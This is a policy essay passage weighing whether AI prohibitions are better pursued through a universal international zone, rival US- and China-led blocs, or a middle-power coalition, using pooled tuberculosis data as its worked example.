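A universal zone would be the most useful for prohibitions, because it would include the countries that most need to restrain their AI, but it would also be the hardest to create. If it needed the consent of 190 governments, and each had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all consented would be 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15 per cent. For five governments it would be 95 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, since governments follow their allies, but Russia and the United States have shown in Geneva how two countries can weaken a text that others support. Majority voting would stop a single government from vetoing the zone, but outvoted governments could still stay out.

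Rival governments are more likely to form separate zones than to share one. China could build a zone around WAICO, and the United States could offer its allies access to American chips and models. Each group might produce good medical software, and competition could lower the price. But patient data would be split between them. For example, India has about a quarter of the world's tuberculosis cases and is outside WAICO, while Indonesia, China and Pakistan are in it and together have nearly as many. A model trained on only one group's data could be less accurate for patients in the other.

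Rival zones would also do little to restrain either side. Each could call its own work medical and accuse the other of hiding military research, and neither would have inspectors in the other's laboratories. The damage would be smaller if some countries belonged to both zones. CCTV News' account of WAICO suggests that China would allow this, and Indonesia or Kenya might then pass test results and data standards from one group to the other. It is less certain whether the United States would share sensitive technology with such a country.

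A zone led by middle powers could start soonest. Turobov and colleagues describe how ASEAN works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that no single power dominates, and how the African Union is building its own institutions. They argue that a group can gain influence by bringing others together even if it doesn't own the leading technology. India, Indonesia, South Africa and Brazil could assemble a large and varied tuberculosis archive with some European money, without first settling the rivalry between the United States and China.

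If the United States stayed out, the zone would lose little data on this disease, because American doctors report only about 10,000 cases a year. China's absence would matter more. Both countries could still send scientists as observers or test the finished model on their own patients. But the zone would depend on American or Chinese suppliers for chips, and either government could pressure a member that worked too closely with the other.

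The prohibitions of a middle-power zone would bind none of the leading frontier developers. Its members could ban social scoring and the misuse of medical records at home, and refuse to host companies escaping stricter rules elsewhere, but they could not slow a race between the United States and China. Slowing that race requires an agreement between those two governments, with inspections both trust. The zone's members can start using AI to screen patients without waiting for such an agreement.
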